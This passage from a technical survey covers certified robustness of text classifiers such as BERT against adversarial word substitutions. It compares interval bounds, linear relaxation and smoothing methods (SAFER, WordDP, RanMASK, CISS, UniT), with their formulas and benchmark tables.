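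Huang and colleagues warned that they had tested only a few layers and that the bounds would probably loosen in deeper networks.

### Why BERT is out of reach

BERT is a transformer, a network built from repeated attention layers, and its standard version has twelve of them. In *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested intervals on much smaller transformers, which they trained from scratch in the ordinary way. They let one word's vector move in any direction and found the largest distance at which they could still prove that the prediction would not change. The table gives averages for ten Yelp reviews. The last column is the distance to the nearest real word that changes the prediction, so no correct certificate for that word's position can cover a larger distance.

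| Attention layers | Radius from IBP | Radius from linear bounds | Nearest harmful word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00031 | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| 2 | 0.00000022 | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| 3 | 0.00000000071 | 0.072 | 1.090 |

Adding a second layer shrank the IBP radius by a factor of about 1,400, and adding a third shrank it by a further factor of about 300. The distance to the nearest harmful word hardly changed, so the collapse came from the bounds and not from the deeper transformers being more fragile by this measure.

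Attention loosens the intervals much more than affine layers do. It scores how relevant one word is to another by multiplying two vectors, the query and the key, coordinate by coordinate and adding up the products. Both vectors depend on words that may change. If two numbers each lie between 1 and 3, their product lies between 1 and 9, so two intervals of width 2 produce one of width 8. The query and key may also depend on the same word, which interval arithmetic ignores. If a coordinate of the query and the matching coordinate of the key both equal x, and x lies between −1 and 1, their product x² cannot be negative, but interval arithmetic gives [−1, 1].

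The softmax function then turns the scores into weights that sum to 1. The upper limit on a word's weight assumes the highest score for that word and the lowest for all the others. If a text has 20 words and every score lies between −5 and 5, each word's weight can be anything from almost 0 to 0.999. The separate intervals do not include the constraint that the weights sum to 1, so the next step, which multiplies the weights by a third set of uncertain vectors, allows for all 20 words having nearly full weight at once.

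IBP can certify models that use attention, and Jia and colleagues certified 72.4% of SNLI with one. But that model was shallow, and its training had included the bounds. BERT is pretrained to predict missing words, a task that does nothing to encourage narrow intervals. In the table of Jia's results, IBP certified no more than 2.3% of texts after ordinary training, even though the networks were small. Fine-tuning BERT on the worst-case loss would start from bounds too wide to give much useful information, and it might undo much of what the model had learned in pretraining. Shi and colleagues left BERT out of their experiments because they considered it too hard to verify tightly.

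Long texts cause a similar problem in LSTMs, where the hidden state passes through the same weights at every word. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, changed one word and increased the number of words after it. In ordinarily trained LSTMs and GRUs (a related design), the radius that IBP could certify was more than 8,000 times smaller when the changed word was 16 steps back. This may help explain why the LSTM trailed the CNN in Jia and colleagues' results.

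### Keeping a formula instead of two numbers

Linear relaxation computes tighter bounds. It bounds each activation above and below by linear functions of the input, and substitutes numbers only at the end. In the "good" example, the true margin is h₁. ReLU never returns less than its input, so h₁ ≥ x₁ − x₂. The right-hand side equals 1 for all three words, so the margin is at least 1 and the text is certified. The bound happens to be exact here because the formula preserves the relationship between x₁ and x₂.

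Shi and colleagues extended the approach to attention. For a product xy with x ≥ ℓₓ and ℓ_y ≤ y ≤ u_y, they used

ℓ_y x + ℓₓ y − ℓₓ ℓ_y ≤ xy ≤ u_y x + ℓₓ y − ℓₓ u_y.

The left side follows from multiplying out (x − ℓₓ)(y − ℓ_y) ≥ 0, and the right side from (x − ℓₓ)(u_y − y) ≥ 0. In the table above, the linear bounds certified about half the distance to the nearest harmful word with one layer, while IBP certified 0.03%. With three layers, the linear bounds' share fell to 7%, so they also loosen with depth, but far more slowly than IBP's. The models had at most three layers and vectors of 256 numbers, and Shi and colleagues removed part of the usual normalisation to make the bounds tighter.

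Early versions of linear relaxation needed a new derivation for each kind of network. Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020) automated the derivation in a software library, auto_LiRPA, described in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*. The library treats a network as a graph of elementary operations and derives the bounds from it, much as standard software derives gradients. The bounds are differentiable, so they can also be used to train networks.

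The library can also limit the number of synonym swaps to δ. Because each word contributes a separate term to a linear bound, the program can go through the text word by word and record the lowest total so far for each number of swaps used. This finds the worst choice of up to δ swaps without listing every combination.

Xu and colleagues tested transformers on SST with up to six swaps. For a transformer with ordinary training and a natural accuracy of 82.0%, IBP certified 0.6% of test sentences and the best linear method certified 38.7%. The same linear method certified nothing for an ordinary LSTM. Training on the bounds raised the transformer's certified accuracy to 76.6% with plain IBP, and to 77.4% with intervals for the inner layers and linear bounds for the last step. Natural accuracy was about 78.5% in both cases, so tighter bounds could have added less than two points to plain IBP's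 certified accuracy. Training on the bounds lowered natural accuracy by more than that, about 3.5 points, and the tighter bounds did not recover the loss.

Other work widened the range of edits. *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training* (2020) lets the user write the allowed edits as a small program. Its method, A3T, splits these edits into two groups. During training, it bounds only one group with intervals and handles the other by adding edited examples to the training data. A later system, ARC, certifies LSTMs against programmed edits that include insertions and deletions. For each position in the text and each set of edits already used, it keeps one box around all the hidden states the LSTM could have reached. This relies on a state that passes from word to word, which a transformer like BERT does not have.

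### How large the models are in 2026

Bounds for transformers have continued to improve. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) tightened the softmax step and left the products in attention to future work. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) tightened the bounds on these products in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*. Shi's upper bound is a plane above the curved surface xy, but a second valid plane fits better in other places. Any weighted average of the two planes is also valid, so Liu and colleagues search for the best weight for each product. With six layers, the certified radius was up to 3.6 times as large as with Shi's method.

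The deepest models Liu and colleagues tested had six layers, half as many as BERT. They also tested TinyBERT, a compressed version of BERT with four layers and vectors of 312 numbers instead of 768, where the radius grew by a factor of up to about 2.7. Each test allowed only one word to change, and they verified finished models without training them for certification.

Tighter bounds have not replaced IBP in training. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) calls IBP the method of choice for computing bounds during training because the resulting loss is easier to optimise, while verifiers use tighter techniques. Xie and Alanwar obtained a similar result on text. They trained small recurrent models with IBP and certified them against synonym swaps in two ways. Plain IBP certified 38.5–59% of reviews, while CROWN-IBP, which adds linear bounds to intervals,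 certified 9–48%. The comparison is a little unfair to linear bounds, since the software used for CROWN-IBP had looser inner intervals than Xie and Alanwar's own IBP code.

Their best-documented model is a simplified recurrent network called minGRU. To update its state, it multiplies each number by a factor between 0 and 1 and adds a new term. The factor is never negative and depends on the input but not on the state, so the update itself adds no looseness as the text grows longer. On IMDB reviews the model reached a natural accuracy of 83.7% and certified about 75% of reviews, close to the 74.2% that Jia's CNN achieved in 2019, though the test conditions were not identical. The network has two layers and vectors of 64 numbers, with no pretraining and no attention.

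None of these papers trains a pretrained transformer on its bounds. Certificates for models of BERT's size depend on smoothing, and intervals at most supplement it, as in the shallow encoder of CISS.

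## Smoothing with random word replacements

Interval bounds loosen at every layer, so they fail on BERT. SAFER avoids this problem by using only the network's outputs. It runs the network on many randomly reworded copies of a text, counts the predictions for each label, and calculates how much those counts could change if an attacker had first swapped some of the words. The possible change depends only on word lists, so the network can have any size or design.

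### How SAFER bounds the vote

Each word w has a substitution set S(w), which contains the words an attacker can replace it with. In *SAFER*, Ye and colleagues add a perturbation set P(w), from which they draw the random replacements. To build it, they link w to its synonyms, those synonyms to their own synonyms, and so on until no new words appear. P(w) contains the whole resulting cluster unless it has more than K words (100 by default), in which case P(w) contains the K words closest to w by cosine similarity.

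A noisy copy Z of a text X replaces every word independently with a random member of its perturbation set, all members being equally likely. The smoothed score of class c is the share of copies that the base model f assigns to it:

g(X, c) = P( f(Z) = c ).

If an attacker replaces w with w′, the noise at that position comes from P(w′) instead of P(w). The overlap q(w) measures how much the two lists share in the worst case:

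q(w) = min |P(w) ∩ P(w′)| / |P(w)|, over all w′ in S(w).

For the whole text, the bound is 1 minus the product of the overlaps:

q_X = 1 − q(w₁) × q(w₂) × … × q(wₙ).

SAFER's theorem is that no allowed substitution can change the score of any class by more than q_X.

The proof compares the possible copies of X with those of an altered text X′. Both collections have the same size, because synonyms belong to the same cluster and their perturbation sets contain either all of it or exactly K words. A random copy of X could also have come from X′ if each of its words lies in both lists, which has a probability of at least 1 − q_X. The base model gives such a copy the same answer whichever text it came from, so only the remaining copies can change the vote. At worst, all the copies that drop out had voted for the true class y, and all the new ones vote for the runner-up y_B. The true class then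 loses q_X and the runner-up gains q_X. The prediction is therefore certified if

g(X, y) − g(X, y_B) > 2q_X.

Ye and colleagues also construct a base model for which this worst case occurs, so no better bound is possible from the two scores alone. The Gaussian radius is likewise the largest that can be guaranteed from the vote share alone.

In a short text where five words have an overlap of 0.9 and the rest have no substitutes, the product is 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59, so q_X is about 0.41 and the gap must exceed 2q_X, or about 0.82. With two classes, the true class needs more than 91% of the vote. SAFER estimates the vote from 5,000 copies, and the allowance for sampling error raises the required gap to about 0.865, which means the true class needs 4,663 of the 5,000 votes. A sixth such word would raise 2q_X to 0.94, and a seventh would raise it to 1.04, making the requirement impossible to meet because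 the gap cannot exceed 1.

### Why long texts can still be certified

If all the words in a 200-word review had the same overlap, that overlap would have to be above 99.65% for a certificate to be possible. Yet SAFER certifies most film reviews, even when the attacker may change every word.

This is possible because, when a cluster has no more than K words, every member has the whole cluster as its perturbation set. Replacing one member with another does not change the noise distribution, so the overlap is 1. Only words from larger clusters can therefore increase q_X.

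If every cluster were small enough, q_X would be 0, and a certificate would require only a majority large enough to rule out sampling error. But the smoothed model could not distinguish any word from its synonyms. It would be a random version of the simple defence that gives all linked words the same vector, which fails when "good" and "terrible" end up in one group. For large clusters, the limit of K keeps the replacements closer to the original word but reduces the overlap below 1.

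Raising K increases the overlaps but brings in loosely related words. Ye and colleagues measured the effect on IMDB with a CNN.

| K | Natural accuracy | Certified accuracy | Certification ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.47% | 65.58% | 74.1% |
| 50 | 88.48% | 77.32% | 87.4% |
| 100 | 88.09% | 81.16% | 92.1% |
| 250 | 84.83% | 79.98% | 94.3% |
| 1000 | 67.54% | 65.13% | 96.4% |

Increasing the noise up to K = 100 raises certified accuracy by more than 15 points and hardly changes natural accuracy. At K = 1000, nearly every correct prediction is certified, but the model makes far more mistakes. The best K is probably between 100 and 250, since certified accuracy at those two values differs by only 1.2 points, a small difference for a test sample of 1,250 reviews.

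*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) reports a larger drop in accuracy for a classifier that takes both text and images. Randomly replacing words throughout the prompt reduced the smoothed model's accuracy from 100% to 75.7% at a corruption rate of 0.1, and to 32.4% at 0.25. When the noise affected only words appended to the prompt, accuracy at 0.25 was still 94.9%.

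### What training can improve

SAFER trains the base model with the cross-entropy loss on texts whose words are drawn at random from the perturbation sets. For BERT, Ye and colleagues compute the features with the pretrained network and train only the top layer.

In interval training, a network can tighten its bounds by moving synonyms closer together. SAFER's q_X is fixed once the word lists and K are chosen, so training can help only by widening the gap in the vote. Cross-entropy does this indirectly, by making the true class more probable on each noisy copy, but the loss doesn't depend on whether the gap for a particular text exceeds 2q_X. *UniT* describes training in word space as almost the same as normal training apart from the altered inputs.

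The experiments suggest that SAFER's main advantage is that it works with stronger networks. With the same type of CNN, it certified 81.16% of IMDB reviews, only 1.4 points more than Jia's interval training. It reached 82.03% with a CNN that reads characters instead of words, which the interval methods could not handle because they draw their boxes around word vectors. With BERT it reached 87.35%, so most of the improvement over intervals came from the change of network.

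On Amazon reviews with five possible labels, SAFER's lead over Jia's method was larger, but its predictions were still both correct and certified for only 24.92% of reviews, compared with 14.00% for Jia's method.

### WordDP and the privacy argument

*Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Attack with Differential Privacy* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2021) derives a certificate from differential privacy, a guarantee designed to protect personal data. The guarantee is that changing one record in a database changes the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε, where a smaller ε means stronger protection. The paper's method, WordDP, treats a text as a database and its words as the records, and extends the guarantee to any two texts that differ by up to L synonym swaps.

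The average score of the true class can then fall by at most a factor of e^ε, and that of any other class can rise by at most the same factor. The prediction is certified if the true class's average score is more than e^(2ε) times that of every other class. With two classes, the true class needs a score above 73% at ε = 0.5 and above 95% at ε = 1.5. In the IMDB experiments, almost no reviews were certified at ε = 1.5.

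The smoothing uses randomly reworded texts, giving more weight to those whose scores are close to the original's. Computing the exact probabilities would require running the model on every allowed text, so Wang and colleagues draw n texts uniformly and weight their scores afterwards. This takes n + 1 runs of the model.

WordDP's condition contains no overlaps, so it doesn't become stricter with each replaceable word. But the privacy argument behind it requires the original and altered texts to have the same list of possible rewordings, and Wang and colleagues make the strong assumption that all synonyms of a word have identical synonym sets. Lists of nearest neighbours rarely satisfy this assumption. If they did, SAFER could use each synonym set as a perturbation set and every overlap would be 1.

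A limit of L swaps creates another difficulty. If an attacker changes L words and the defender's noise then changes L others, the result is a text that the noise around the original could never produce. WordDP's privacy proof doesn't cover this case, so its certificates for a limited number of swaps look less secure than SAFER's. SAFER's theorem handles the limit directly by multiplying only the L smallest overlaps.

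The test results are inconclusive. Wang and colleagues attacked texts that had received certificates and counted how many altered versions the model classified correctly. The best result was 97.2% on IMDB but only 71.9% on AG News, where their undefended network, a small LSTM, had 91.8% accuracy on unaltered texts. The attack took its synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database, and also swapped named entities, so many of the failures may have involved words outside the certified sets. The IMDB result doesn't show that WordDP beats interval training, for which the paper lists 72.2%, because WordDP's figure covers only texts with certificates, while the interval figure also includes texts without them.

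In these tests, WordDP took 6.25 seconds per IMDB review and SAFER took 230.35. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the time SAFER spends comparing word lists. But each overlap depends only on the word, so a program could compute every overlap once and store the results, which should remove much of the delay.

### RanMASK and changes to any word

SAFER and WordDP assume that the defender knows the attacker's synonym list. *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) drops this assumption. Its method, RanMASK, hides a fixed share of the words at random and takes a vote over the classifier's predictions on many such copies. BERT suits this noise because its pretraining consisted largely of filling in hidden words. The certificate covers any change to a limited number of words, including misspellings such as "fo0tba1l".

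If the noise hides every word the attacker changed, the masked copies of the original and altered texts are identical. Only copies that show at least one changed word can give a different answer. For a text of h words with k left visible and d changed, the share of such copies is

Δ = 1 − C(h − d, k) / C(h, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Let p be the true class's share of the vote on the original text, and let β be its share among the copies that show a changed position. The attack can cost the true class at most βΔ, so the prediction is certified if p − βΔ > ½.

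A 40-word news item with 90% of its words hidden has four visible words. If an attacker changes five words, the proportion of masked copies with at least one changed word visible is Δ = 1 − 52,360/91,390 ≈ 0.43. If the attacker changes seven words, Δ is about 0.55, and no certificate is possible because most copies have a changed word visible.

The weak point is β, which depends on the words the attacker chooses. Zeng and colleagues estimated it for randomly chosen positions, found it very close to p, and used p in its place. A real attacker would choose the most informative words, and the classifier may predict the true class much more often than average on copies that show those words.

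Suppose p = 0.90 in the example with five changed words. Setting β = p gives 0.90 − 0.90 × 0.427 ≈ 0.516, so the text receives a certificate. But if every copy that shows any of the five words voted for the true class, β would be 1 and the result would be 0.473, so the attacker could win the vote. The certificates are therefore reliable against changes at typical positions, but they don't fully cover the worst case.

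In *CERT-ED*, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) reran RanMASK on several datasets. The table combines some of their results with the original results. The second-to-last column shows the largest number of changed words for which at least half of the test texts had a certificate.

| Data | Words hidden | Natural accuracy | Median certified changes | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 40% | 96.2% | 1 | Zeng and colleagues |
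| AG News | 90% | 91.1% | 5 | Zeng and colleagues |
| AG News | 90% | 92.4% | 4 | *CERT-ED* |
| SST | 30% | 92.4% | 1 | Zeng and colleagues |
| SST | 70% | 83.3% | 2 | Zeng and colleagues |
| SST | 90% | 49.6% | none | Zeng and colleagues |
| IMDB | 90% | 86.9% | 2 | *CERT-ED* |
| LUN (unreliable news) | 90% | 97.9% | 6 | *CERT-ED* |

The task seems to matter more than text length, since the IMDB and LUN texts have similar average lengths of 231 and 270 words. A news article contains many clues to its subject or reliability, but the sentiment of a short review may depend on one word, such as "love", which 90% masking usually hides.

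This kind of certificate is also less useful for sentiment classification. RanMASK's guarantee covers replacing "love" with "hate", which changes the correct answer, so a good classifier should change its prediction and not receive the certificate. SAFER avoids this problem to the extent that its synonym lists preserve meaning, and it can certify a text even when every word changes. RanMASK can certify replacements that are not on any list, but only a few at a time.

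Zeng and colleagues also found that voting can make smoothed models look more robust under attack than they are. On AG News, SAFER's accuracy under TextFooler was 78.6% when the copies voted, but 26.1% when the model averaged their raw scores. The votes were almost unanimous, so changing one word rarely altered the count, and the attack had nothing to guide its search. For RanMASK with 90% masking, the two figures were much closer, at 51.9% and 47.3%. Zeng and colleagues recommend averaging the scores when testing a defence. These results don't affect SAFER's certificate, which applies to the voting model.

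Later work kept the voting but changed the noise or the task. *RobustMask* (2025) applies random masking to models that rank documents. Huang, Marchant and colleagues point out that a certificate covering only substitutions no longer applies if a single word is inserted. CERT-ED therefore deletes words at random, which lets it cover insertions and deletions as well. *AdaptDel* (2025), by Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, adjusts the share of deleted words to the length of the text.

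## Smoothing with Gaussian noise behind an interval encoder

CISS (Causal Intervention by Semantic Smoothing) combines interval bounds with Gaussian smoothing. Zhao and colleagues use intervals in a shallow first stage to bound how far substitutions can move a text's vector, and smooth everything after that stage.

### From a text to a certificate

The first stage is a small CNN, the encoder, which turns a text x into a vector s(x). IBP carries the substitution sets through the encoder and gives each coordinate i of the vector a lower limit ℓᵢ and an upper limit uᵢ. The vectors of all allowed texts lie inside the resulting box, so none of them can be farther from s(x) than the farthest corner. CISS uses that distance as the substitution radius:

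R̂ = √( Σᵢ max(uᵢ − sᵢ, sᵢ − ℓᵢ)² ).

If a vector has four coordinates and the farther ends of their intervals are 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4 away, then R̂ = √(0.01 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.16) = 0.5. The true maximum may be smaller, because the intervals are too wide or because no single text moves all four coordinates to their far ends.

CISS then adds Gaussian noise to s(x). A second CNN, the decoder, converts the noisy vector into input for BERT, which predicts the class. The decoder and BERT together form the base model. The Gaussian theorem holds for any base model, so CISS doesn't need to carry intervals through BERT's twelve layers.

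CISS computes the lower bound p on the winning class's vote share as Cohen and colleagues do, with batches of 50 and 30,000 noisy copies. The text receives a certificate if p is above ½ and

R̂ ≤ R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

The smoothed model then gives all allowed texts the same class, because their vectors all lie within the certified radius. Only p depends on sampling, so the 99.9% confidence level applies to the vote, not to R̂.

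### Training both radii at once

The training loss has two parts:

L = L_cls + γ max(0, R̂ − R + m).

L_cls is the cross-entropy on the noisy vectors. The second term is a hinge, which is zero once R exceeds R̂ by at least m. Zhao and colleagues set σ = 1, γ = 4 and m = 1. They first train on the cross-entropy alone until it stops improving, then add the hinge term and gradually raise its weight. During training they compute R from the model's class probabilities, because vote counts have no useful gradient. They draw only one noise sample per text, so this R is a rough estimate.

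Suppose R̂ is 1.5 and, in a two-class task, the model gives the true class a probability of 0.98 on the noisy copy. Then R ≈ 2.05. The cross-entropy is 0.02, but the hinge term is 1.5 − 2.05 + 1 = 0.45, and multiplying it by γ gives 1.8. The hinge term therefore makes up nearly all of the loss, even though R is already larger than R̂. Training can lower the loss by narrowing the encoder's intervals, which reduces R̂, or by making the prediction more confident under noise, which increases R.

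Zhao and colleagues also prove that L is an upper bound on the expected share of texts without a certificate, provided that γm is at least 1. A correctly classified text without a certificate has a hinge term of at least m, so it adds at least γm to the loss. For a misclassified text, the proof requires a cross-entropy of at least 1. This holds with base-2 logarithms, but with natural logarithms the cross-entropy can be as low as 0.69, so the proof needs a small rescaling.

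Their ablations use 300 noise samples at 95% confidence to save time. The table gives certified robust accuracy.

| γ | m | γm | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 73.38% | 48.13% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 89.72% | 71.20% |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 90.47% | 75.25% |
| 8 | 1 | 8 | 90.15% | 74.37% |
| 4 | −0.5 | −2 | 81.70% | 66.40% |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 89.65% | 70.26% |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 90.33% | 75.20% |

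Zhao and colleagues take these results as support for the bound. The support is partial, since accuracy doesn't seem to change distinctly at γm = 1. With m = 0 the bound does not apply, yet accuracy is within a point of the setting with γ = 2 and m = 1, where it does. The results do show that a weak penalty lowers accuracy, especially on IMDB's longer texts.

The noise level σ matters much less, because the encoder adapts its vectors to it.

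### The causal argument

Zhao and colleagues arrived at this design through causal inference. In their example, professional film critics use more jargon than other reviewers and are harsher. A classifier may therefore learn to treat jargon as a sign of a negative review, and an attacker can exploit this by adding jargon to a favourable one. Style is a confounder here because it influences both the text and the label.

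The usual remedy is to estimate p(y | do(x)), the distribution of labels if someone set the text to x by intervention, so that style no longer influenced the choice of text. It can be computed by averaging over the styles n:

p(y | do(x)) = ∫ p(y | x, n) p(n) dn.

A smoothed model also averages over a random quantity, and Zhao and colleagues treat its Gaussian noise as the style variable.

The guarantee doesn't depend on this interpretation. The proof uses only the Gaussian theorem and the bound R̂, and nothing in the training loss makes the noise resemble differences in style. The causal graph is also open to dispute. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) describes CISS in its own terms, but a table elsewhere in the survey lists review sentiment classification as anticausal, meaning that the label, here the reviewer's opinion, gives rise to the text. In CISS's graph,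 the text gives rise to the label. If the anticausal reading is right, rewriting a review would not change the reviewer's opinion, so p(y | do(x)) would be the same for every text and useless for classification, although CISS's certificates would still be valid.

### Results under one substitution table

Zhao and colleagues tested all methods with Jia's substitution table and did not limit how many words an attacker could change. They also ran ASCC, an attack that searches for the worst mixture of substitute vectors and then converts it back into words.

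| Method | Yelp: certified | Yelp: under attack | IMDB: certified | IMDB: under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | – | 50.09% | – | 5.68% |
| Intervals, CNN | 83.81% | 84.45% | 68.60% | 74.80% |
| SAFER, BERT | 80.63% | 80.63% | 69.20% | 69.20% |
| CISS, BERT | 90.58% | 91.72% | 76.45% | 78.29% |

CISS leads the next-best certified score by 6.8 points on Yelp and 7.2 on IMDB. Its lead over SAFER might be smaller with other word lists, because Jia's list especially hurts SAFER. Its lead over the interval-trained CNN isn't affected in this way, and suggests that CISS benefits from BERT's greater ability. Zhao and colleagues also tried intervals on BERT, but the bounds were too loose to produce a score.

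Certifying the 25,000 IMDB test reviews took about 12 hours on one V100. Most of the sampling adds little. With 300 samples at 95% confidence, the largest possible R falls from 3.50σ to 2.33σ, but CISS lost only 0.1 points on Yelp and 1.2 on IMDB. Few certified texts can therefore have needed a radius near the upper limit.

CISS scored two points lower on Yelp when Ye and colleagues reran it for *UniT*. The number of samples also cannot explain this drop, since Zhao and colleagues reached 90.47% with only 300. A different training run or word list is a more likely cause. Ye and colleagues left out IMDB, which has 25,000 training texts, because they found that CISS's training worked only on datasets with more than 100,000.

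Zhao and colleagues also tested CISS against two attacks that combined word substitutions with changes it had not seen in training. One rewrote the syntax, and the other repeated, deleted and replaced words. CISS scored 80.7% and 83.1% on Yelp, about seven points above the interval-trained CNN both times. This is encouraging, but R̂ covers only substitutions, so CISS gives no guarantee against either kind of edit.

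### Whether loose intervals hold CISS back

Ye and colleagues argue that the interval encoder limits CISS because its R̂ is too large. As evidence, they retrained CISS on Yelp with a smaller and a larger estimate in the hinge term. To get these estimates, they multiplied the smallest and largest deviations that the intervals allow in any coordinate by √d, where d is the number of coordinates. In the four-coordinate example above, the lower estimate is 2 × 0.1 = 0.2, the original R̂ is 0.5 and the upper estimate is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8.

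| Estimate in the loss | Natural accuracy | Certification ratio | Certified robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 96.34% | 0.81% | 0.78% |
| Original R̂ | 93.88% | 94.38% | 88.60% |
| Upper | 89.57% | 99.56% | 89.18% |

They conclude that the interval estimate makes the penalty somewhat too strict, which prevents CISS from balancing accuracy against certification, and that the intervals should be removed.

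The result for the upper estimate weakens this argument. This estimate is looser than the original R̂ and makes the penalty even stricter, so it should have reduced certified accuracy if excessive strictness were the main obstacle, but certified accuracy rose by 0.58 points. All three estimates also come from the same intervals, so the experiment doesn't show how CISS would perform with a tighter valid bound.

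The collapse with the lower estimate is simpler to explain. This estimate depends only on the least sensitive coordinate. If substitutions hardly affect that coordinate, the estimate is close to zero, and the penalty no longer pushes the encoder to keep the vectors of allowed texts close together. The encoder needs that pressure no matter how tight its intervals are.

The small gain from the upper estimate is harder to interpret. A stronger penalty might explain it, but Zhao and colleagues gained nothing from raising γ to 8 or m to 2. The upper estimate also depends only on the widest coordinate, so the penalty narrows that one first, which may happen to work well. The gain could also be due to chance. The test set of 126,670 reviews is large enough to make sampling error small, but *UniT* gives only one result per setting, and the two papers' scores for CISS differ by more than three times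 the gain.

The three rows may all be points on one trade-off curve. None is better than another on both natural and certified accuracy, and the upper estimate lowers natural accuracy by 4.3 points while raising certified accuracy by 0.58. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) recommends comparing whole curves, because a single setting can mislead. It tuned interval-based methods for images in this way and found, as *CTBENCH* had, that many published settings were poorly tuned. A similar search over γ and m would show whether CISS can reach a better balance while keeping its intervals.

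Zhao and colleagues' attack results check looseness more directly. A perfect certificate for their trained models would raise certified accuracy by at most 1.1 points on Yelp and 1.8 on IMDB, because it is already that close to accuracy under attack.

Loose intervals could still make the encoder discard more information than necessary during training. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (Balauca, Müller and colleagues, 2024) describes this over-regularisation in image classifiers. Tighter bounds don't reliably fix it, because they make the loss harder to minimise, as *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) found. In one comparison by Balauca and colleagues, intervals gave 91.23% certified accuracy and a much tighter method gave 90.04%. The tighter method reached 91.88% once they smoothed the loss by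 averaging over small random changes to the weights. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2023) likewise found that a closer approximation to the worst-case loss does not always improve the trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

In *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) measured how loose IBP's bounds are by comparing the box that IBP computes with the smallest box that contains the network's outputs. They found that IBP training brings the two much closer together but somewhat reduces accuracy. CISS's encoder is shallow and trains on its own intervals, so its bounds may be fairly tight. The equivalent test for CISS would be to search the allowed texts for the largest movement of s(x) and compare it with R̂.

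One result from Ye and colleagues fits their explanation better. In their own model, which has no interval encoder, the original estimate gave higher certified accuracy than either alternative. That model also differs from CISS in other ways, so the intervals may not be the only reason.

### Two kinds of smoothing with few parts in common

The case for a unified framework doesn't depend on whether the intervals are loose. SAFER and CISS both smooth a BERT classifier against synonym substitutions, but they share little else.

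| | SAFER (word space) | CISS (latent space) |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | random synonyms | Gaussian noise on the encoder's vector |
| Certificate requires | a vote gap above 2q_X | R̂ ≤ R |
| Effect of substitutions | q_X, fixed by the word lists | R̂, which training can reduce |
| Modules added to BERT | none | CNN encoder and decoder |
| Training loss | cross-entropy | cross-entropy and a hinge term on the radii |

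Ye and colleagues call this a structural gap, and it means progress on one method rarely helps the other. A tighter bound on CISS's encoder doesn't help SAFER, which has no such encoder. Better perturbation sets would raise SAFER's overlaps, but CISS doesn't use overlaps. The hinge term doesn't transfer directly either, because SAFER has no radii to compare, though a similar penalty on the vote gap is conceivable.

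A later variant, *Random Smooth-based Certified Defense against Text Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024), adds Gaussian noise to the word vectors, with a separate noise level for each word. Its loss penalises changes in the output under noise and moves synonyms closer together. The paper reports accuracy under attack, such as 40.5% for BERT on IMDB under BAE, but gives no certified accuracy to compare with the scores of SAFER and CISS.

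## Moving both kinds of training to the word embeddings

UniT removes CISS's interval encoder and adds the Gaussian noise earlier, to the vectors that BERT looks up for each word. Random synonyms enter the model at the same point, so both kinds of training can use the same network.

### One entry point for two kinds of noise

Let u(w) be BERT's vector for word w, with its 768 coordinates, and let x = [u(w₁), …, u(wₙ)] stand for a text of n words. UniT trains the base model on one of two altered versions of x:

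Type I: x′ = [u(w′₁), …, u(w′ₙ)], where each w′ᵢ is a random substitute for wᵢ.

Type II: x + δ, where δ ~ N(0, σ²I).

Either version then passes through the same feature extractor and classifier head, although Ye and colleagues train a separate model for each type.

For Type I, this is the same computation as in SAFER. BERT first looks up word vectors, so the result is the same whether it receives the substituted words or their vectors. In the Type I experiments, SAFER and UniT differ only in their training loss. The new framework therefore matters mainly for Type II, where it replaces CISS's encoder and decoder.

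### An exact substitution radius

A Gaussian certificate needs R̂, the greatest distance that substitutions can move the text. At the word vectors, the squared distance between the original and an altered text is a sum with one term per word:

‖x′ − x‖² = ‖u(w′₁) − u(w₁)‖² + … + ‖u(w′ₙ) − u(wₙ)‖².

Each term depends on a single word, and an attacker can choose each substitute independently of the others. The sum is therefore largest when every term is largest. If vᵢ is the distance from wᵢ to the farthest word in its substitution set, then

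R̂ = √(v₁² + v₂² + … + vₙ²).

This value is exact because the text that uses the farthest substitute at every position is allowed and reaches it. It also takes little computation. A 200-word text with eight alternatives for each word has about 10¹⁹¹ versions, but R̂ requires only 1,600 distances.

Intervals can overstate the distance even at this early point. Suppose a word has the vector (0, 0) and its two substitutes are at (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both substitutes are at a distance of 1, but the box around them has a corner 1.41 away at (1, 1), where no word lies. With eight substitutes, the box can overstate the distance by a factor of up to √8, or about 2.8. CISS also carries its boxes through the encoder, which can loosen them further.

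The formula works only where each vector depends on one word. After BERT's first attention layer, every vector depends on the whole text, so changing one word can move all of them. Finding the farthest combination would then require searching the allowed texts or using bounds instead.

The certificate can be conservative even when R̂ is exact, because the Gaussian theorem covers every point within the certified radius R, and almost none of those points correspond to a text. The model may therefore classify all allowed texts correctly even when R̂ is larger than R.

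### The theorem and the model it covers

UniT's theorem combines this R̂ with the guarantee that Cohen and colleagues proved for images. Let h be the function that takes a text's vectors and returns the class with the highest score. Let p_y be the probability that h(x + δ) is the true class y, and p_B the highest probability of any other class. If p_y is at least p_B and

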